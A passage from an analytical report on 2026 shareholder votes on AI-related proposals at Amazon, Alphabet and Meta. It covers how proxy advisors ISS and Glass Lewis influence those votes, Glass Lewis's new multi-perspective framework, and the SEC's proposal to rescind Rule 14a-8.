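| Amazon | Report on data centers and climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | Not dual-class |
| Alphabet | Report on data centers and climate targets | — | 7.4% | 16% |
| Meta | Report on data centers and climate targets | — | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet | Report on sources of AI training data | 12.4% | 12.3% | 26% |
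| Meta | Report on sources of AI training data | 9.9% | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet | Make audit committee responsible for AI | — | 3.7% | 8% |

Amazon's data center proposal received the highest official vote of any AI proposal at the three companies. Outside investors seem to have viewed the similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in much the same way, and they gave more support to the requests about training data.

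Requests to change how the board works received the least support. Support for making Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI fell from 7.4% in 2024 to 3.7%. Glass Lewis suggests that investors will not override a board unless the proponent identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may worry about overloading audit committees. In 2024, Glass Lewis itself supported the Alphabet proposal but opposed creating a new AI committee at Amazon. Cave and colleagues suggest it may have found the Amazon proposal too prescriptive.

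Glass Lewis also reports that a proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon won 0.001% of the vote, which is probably wrong. Amazon has more than 10 billion shares, and if 7 billion of them were voted, 0.001% would be 70,000 shares. Even "anti-ESG" proposals average more than a thousand times that level of support. Someone may have printed the fraction 0.001 as a percentage, in which case the result was 0.1%, still very low. The vote count that Amazon filed with the SEC on Form 8-K is the figure to use.

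Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 9.8% in 2025 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Repeated requests lost little or no support, so the average probably fell more because new proposals were less popular than because investors changed their minds. Glass Lewis gives an average of 21.4% for 2024, but Cave and colleagues list eight AI proposals at these companies that year, with an average of 15% and a maximum of 19.1%. Glass Lewis must have used a different set of proposals or a different calculation.

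### Why the firms' totals differ

Mishra reports 13 AI proposals on US ballots for the whole 2026 season, through June 30, with average support of 7.8%. Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 4* (2026) counts 11, including one at Shopify, a Canadian company, with average support of 8.9%.

The most likely reason is that the firms define an AI proposal differently. Hong's ISS study, *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, included proposals that never mention AI if AI is a substantial part of the company's business strategy. Under that definition, a proposal on child safety or water use at a large technology company could count. Mishra does not say whether the 2026 total uses the same definition.

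A few unpopular proposals would be enough to explain the gap in average support. The 13 proposals ISS counted averaged 7.8%, which adds up to about 101 percentage points, and the 11 Glass Lewis counted averaged 8.9%, which adds up to about 98. If ISS counted all ten of Glass Lewis's US proposals plus three more, and Glass Lewis's other proposal, at Shopify, won 5%, then ISS's three extra proposals averaged about 3%.

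Glass Lewis's own counts are also inconsistent. In July it reported that AI proposals had reached double digits across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and it mentioned others at Walmart and the utility Southern Company. Those come to at least 12, more than its September total for all companies. Comparisons between years are therefore more reliable if they use one publication, or better, follow the same request at the same company.

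### Proposals that never reached a vote

The counts also leave out proposals that companies excluded or shareholders withdrew. Mishra says shareholders filed 18 AI proposals in 2026. Five of them did not reach a ballot.

Until recently, the SEC's staff strongly influenced whether shareholders voted on AI proposals. Before their 2024 meetings, Apple and Disney asked the staff for permission to exclude the AFL-CIO's request for a report on AI, arguing that it concerned ordinary business. The staff refused both. Apple's shareholders then gave the proposal 37.5% support, while the AFL-CIO withdrew the one at Disney after the company promised better disclosure. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that it would stop reviewing most such requests. A company in Apple's position could then exclude the proposal without the staff's view, though it would risk a lawsuit.

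E&S proposals overall were no more likely to be excluded than before. Mishra's figures imply that companies excluded 21% of those filed by June 30, 2026, compared with 23% a year earlier.

Amazon's ballot may be an exception. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals. Glass Lewis reports that SEC staff agreed to five of the exclusions, shareholders withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none went to a vote. If each of the seven had the same one-in-three chance of reaching a vote as in 2025, there would be about a 6% chance that none did. The end of SEC review is a plausible explanation, but seven proposals at one company are too few to confirm it. Glass Lewis does not say how many of the seven concerned AI.

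## What two dominant advisors mean for AI votes

The Justice Department said in August 2026 that ISS and Glass Lewis control more than 90% of the proxy advice market. This is the most recent estimate, but the department gave it while announcing closer scrutiny of the industry. Lux and colleagues give the same figure but cite a 2018 paper, so it may be old. The figure also measures the firms' share of the market for advice, not their control of votes.

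### How shared advice concentrates votes

Suppose investors who always follow ISS cast 15% of the votes on an AI proposal, investors who always follow Glass Lewis cast 5%, and 10% of the remaining votes favor the proposal. It gets 8% of the vote if both firms oppose it, 13% if only Glass Lewis supports it, 23% if only ISS does, and 28% if both do.

When Glass Lewis and ISS agree, they influence the investors who follow either firm in the same direction. They agreed on nine of the ten AI proposals for which both recommendations are public. When they disagree, their followers' votes partly offset each other, and investors who use the reports as research must choose between two opposing arguments.

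Lux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Paul Rose of Ohio State University, which found that 114 institutional investors, together managing $5 trillion, voted with one of the two firms at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. But about 95% of ballot items are uncontroversial, so an investor could reject the advice on one contested item in ten and still reach 99.5%.

The largest managers are more independent of the advisors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 meetings. Heath and colleagues found that when ISS and management disagreed, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time, and these three did so more often. The advisors therefore probably influence mainly smaller managers.

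### The gap in votes in 2026

*Staying Alive* (2026), by Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, is the most current evidence on ISS's influence. It compares average shareholder support for items that ISS supported with average support for items it opposed, at S&P 500 meetings held between January 1 and June 30, 2026. The table shows how often ISS went against management, which for a shareholder proposal means supporting the proposal.

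| Item | ISS against management, 2025 | 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say on pay | 9.2% | 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
| Directors without a rival | 2.5% | 3.0% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |
| Governance proposals | 55% | 66% | 35 points | 23 points |
| Social proposals | 15% | 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
| Environmental proposals | 0% | 6% | — | 30 points |

Pay plans that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed. Teneo concludes that ISS's influence has not waned, but these figures don't prove it. ISS and investors may react to the same facts, such as a large bonus after a bad year, and many investors would have voted against those plans without advice.

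The gap can also widen because ISS backs fewer proposals, even if its recommendations don't influence any votes. For example, ten proposals might win 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% whatever ISS recommends. If ISS backs the five most popular, they average 19% and the rest average 6%, a gap of 13 points. If it backs only the most popular, the gap is 25 points.

Teneo's figures mostly fit this pattern. The gap grew where ISS opposed management less often and shrank where it did so more often. The environmental figure depends on the two proposals, out of 34, that ISS supported.

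Comparing institutions with individual shareholders, who mostly don't see ISS's reports, gives somewhat better evidence. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022) found that when ISS opposed management, support was 50.7 points lower among institutions but only 1.8 points lower among individuals. Lux and colleagues take this as evidence that the recommendation itself drives institutional votes, since individuals were judging the same proposals. But ISS surveys institutions before it writes its rules, so part of the difference could come from opinions that ISS and institutions share.

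Malenko and Shen (2016) ran a cleaner test on say-on-pay votes. They compared companies just above and just below a cutoff that ISS uses to screen pay, which should be nearly alike except in how ISS treats them. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) lists their study among those that document a substantial effect of recommendations on votes. ISS therefore probably causes some of the 28-point gap, but Teneo's comparison can't show how much.

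### What this implies for AI proposals

Teneo does not report AI proposals separately, and there are too few for a similar comparison. US shareholders voted on 13 in the 2026 season. If ISS supported them as often as it supported social proposals at S&P 500 companies, it backed about two.

Such a small sample can be misleading, as earlier votes show. The proposal for a report on AI misinformation won a larger share of the vote at Microsoft in 2023, where both advisors opposed it, than at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, where both supported it but the founders' extra votes held down the result.

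A favorable recommendation is unlikely to make a typical AI proposal pass, though it could turn a result that a board can ignore into an embarrassing one. AI proposals averaged 7.8% support in 2026. Even if ISS caused the whole 24-point gap on social proposals, and its support added that much to an average AI proposal, the result would be about 32%, well short of a majority. At Meta, outside shareholders cast roughly 39% of the votes, so a 24-point swing among them would raise the official result by only about nine points.

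In Glass Lewis's 2025 survey, 29% of US investors had no voting policy on AI. Investors without a view of their own have more reason to adopt an advisor's, so the advice could plausibly matter more for AI than for older subjects, though this has not been tested.

### Discretion and conflicts of interest

If investors adopt the advisors' views, it matters how the advisors form them. Critics object that case-by-case rules hide how much discretion an advisor uses. Lee and Souther found that about 15% of the ISS guidelines applied to shareholder proposals were case-by-case early in their study period, compared with about 45% in 2021.

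Lee and Souther collected 5,185 shareholder proposals from February 2009 through 2021 to test how well ISS's written guidelines explain its advice. They gave Llama 3.3, an AI model from Meta, the text of each proposal, the sponsor's argument and the board's reply, and asked it to vote "for" or "against". The model agreed with ISS on 71.7% of the proposals. They then added the matching ISS guideline, which existed for 4,566 proposals, and agreement was 75%. Agreement was lowest when the guideline called for a case-by-case decision.

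A program that always answered "for" would probably have matched ISS more often than the model's 75%. ISS supported 74.1% of all the proposals in the sample and generally opposed those without a guideline. If it opposed most of those, it supported at least 77% of the proposals that had one. Agreement also varied by model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 matched ISS on only 66% of proposals when it had the guidelines. A disagreement between the model and ISS is therefore weak evidence that ISS departed from its rules.

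The comparison between companies is more informative, because the same model judged all of them. Companies that disclosed hiring an outside governance consultant had 507 proposals on their ballots. On these, agreement between ISS and the model fell from 74.7% to 70.2%. The share of proposals that ISS opposed and the model supported, which is the outcome management would want, rose from 12.3% to 19.9%. The pattern held after controlling for features of the proposal and the company.

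Lee and Souther do not attribute the pattern to any single cause. Companies rarely name the consultant they hire, so the consultant may have no connection with ISS. Companies that hire one may also lobby harder in other ways, and they tend to write longer replies to the proposal. The study's sample ends before the AI votes of 2023 to 2026, but ISS now judges AI proposals under the kind of rule where agreement was lowest.

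Li (2016) found that ISS became tougher on companies likely to be its consulting clients after Glass Lewis, which then sold no consulting, began to cover them. Lux and colleagues infer that ISS had earlier been lenient with them for commercial reasons. But Li had no usable client list and treated the 1,000 largest companies as the likely clients, so the result might partly reflect how competition affects research on large companies. According to Lee and Souther, Glass Lewis has since started selling consulting too, which makes it a less independent check on ISS.

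The advisors reply that their published guidelines provide an objective framework and that safeguards such as ISS's firewall keep their consulting separate from their voting advice. A good argument for case-by-case rules is that they let an analyst treat a chatbot maker and a grocery chain differently. Critics who complain of one-size-fits-all advice want more of this judgment, though other critics distrust it. Lux and colleagues propose that ISS publish its list of corporate clients, which would let outsiders test for favoritism without removing analysts' judgment.

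### Glass Lewis after its benchmark

Glass Lewis plans to replace its single view with several because "a single perspective is no longer sufficient," according to its position paper, quoted in The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). The change also followed Republican criticism of its environmental and diversity policies.

Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026) reports that the firm described four proposed perspectives to clients on August 26, 2026:

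- Business Fundamentals, which is flexible about governance at companies with strong shareholder returns
- Foundational Governance, which applies core governance standards
- Global Stewardship, which adds scrutiny of financially material sustainability risks
- Sustainability Focused, which also covers risks that may become material only in the long run

The change will come later than Glass Lewis first planned. The benchmark will still apply in the 2027 season with limited revisions, and Glass Lewis aims to start the new system in September 2027, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework*. Meridian Compensation Partners notes that companies whose financial year follows the calendar year will not face the new system until spring 2028.

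None of the four descriptions mentions AI, so it is unclear what will happen to Glass Lewis's AI guideline. The guideline's rule on incidents that harm shareholders could fit under any of the four perspectives. Glass Lewis's request that every company using AI disclose board oversight fits the two sustainability perspectives best. Under Business Fundamentals, Glass Lewis might overlook poor disclosure at a technology company with excellent returns, and many of the companies that receive AI proposals fit that description.

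With this change, Glass Lewis could give different recommendations on the same AI proposal under its four perspectives. Its influence would shrink only if clients were spread across the four. Glass Lewis says most clients already use custom or thematic policies, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, so the effect on votes may be modest. Outsiders will notice the change more, because they will no longer have a single Glass Lewis position to report.

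The effect of the merger with Clarity AI is less certain. Dina reports that the firms plan to link sustainability data with governance research and voting, but they announced no new voting rule. Most of Clarity AI's clients are in Europe, where the firms say investors hold more than 80% of the world's sustainable fund assets. That gives Glass Lewis a commercial reason to keep offering advice sympathetic to AI proposals, even if American clients want less of it.

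### Investors who leave

In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm cut its ties with proxy advisors, and Wells Fargo announced its own voting system. Both are moving to AI-based tools. According to Lux and colleagues, the two banks manage more than $7 trillion in assets.

Their departure makes the advice less influential, but probably by less than that sum suggests, because large managers were already the least likely to follow it. Losing smaller investors would matter more. Broadridge, which distributes and processes proxy votes, is developing a platform for them that extracts data from proxy statements, reportedly with 95% accuracy before human review. ISS has responded to the same demand by selling research without recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025).

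AI tools will not necessarily make funds' votes more varied. If hundreds of funds gave the same model similar instructions, its errors and biases would affect them all. Llama and Qwen3 differed in Lee and Souther's tests, which suggests that the choice of model could then matter as much as the choice of advisor does now.

### Government pressure on the firms

President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisors on December 11, 2025. It directed the SEC and other agencies to examine whether ISS and Glass Lewis had broken rules or antitrust law in their treatment of environmental and social issues, according to Cooley's *A Harbinger of DOJ Antitrust Actions Against ISS and Glass Lewis?* It also told the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to consider new regulations.

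Florida's attorney general had already filed an antitrust suit that November. Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026) reports that at least thirteen states have proposed or enacted laws imposing disclosure or other duties on proxy advisors.

On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that it did not intend to challenge the firm under antitrust law. The withdrawal gives ISS less assurance that it won't be challenged, but it is not a lawsuit and takes away no legal right. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) explains that such a letter states the department's intention only on the day it is written.

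The department had written the letter on the understanding that ISS would advise on corporate governance votes and stay out of companies' operations. That distinction is harder to apply to AI proposals, because many concern how a company uses AI in its daily business.

These measures don't stop either firm from supporting AI proposals, but they could make both more cautious. Teneo suggests that scrutiny after the executive order contributed to ISS's low support for environmental and social proposals. The timing only partly supports this, because ISS's support for social proposals had already fallen from 46% in 2024 to 15% in the first half of 2025, before Trump signed the order. It fell only to 13% afterward. Broader political pressure or weaker proposals could explain the earlier drop.

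The government's power to go further is uncertain. Courts overturned a 2020 SEC rule on proxy advisors because the SEC lacked the authority to make it.

### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

The largest threat to AI proposals is a possible rule change that targets their access to the ballot rather than the advisors. On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which gets shareholder proposals into proxy statements. If the rule is rescinded, state law, or a company's own governing documents where state law allows, would decide whether a proposal gets in.

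The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, intrudes on state corporate law, and has discouraged states from writing their own rules. It also says many of the original reasons for the rule have not held up. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a guide for investors who want Congress to oppose the change, reports that the SEC estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal.

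McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He argues that proposals warn companies of risks cheaply and that boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. He also cites research that links the passage of a governance proposal to an abnormal stock return of 1.3%. That is a reasonable argument for governance proposals, but it barely applies to AI proposals, which almost never pass and mostly ask for reports. A better argument for AI proposals is that they can prompt disclosure without passing, as the AFL-CIO's did at Disney.

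A second change would make it harder for a shareholder to raise an AI proposal at the meeting after the company had left it out of its proxy materials. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that the company could vote other shareholders' proxies on the proposal if the proxy statement briefly described it and how the company would vote, and the proxy card had a box for refusing permission. Anyone who left the box blank would in effect let management vote their shares. One box could cover several proposals, so an investor might not be able to refuse permission on AI alone.

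Rescission would therefore affect whether AI proposals reach a ballot, and the advisors' rules on these proposals would matter little at companies that kept them off. Investors worried about AI would then have to rely more on votes against directors. ISS has no specific AI rule for those votes, and Glass Lewis normally opposes directors over AI only after an incident.

The comment period closed on November 20. As of December 1, the SEC had not held a final vote, but it could do so before the 2027 season. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could then pause the change, while market participants warn of a "race to bottom" as states compete to attract companies.
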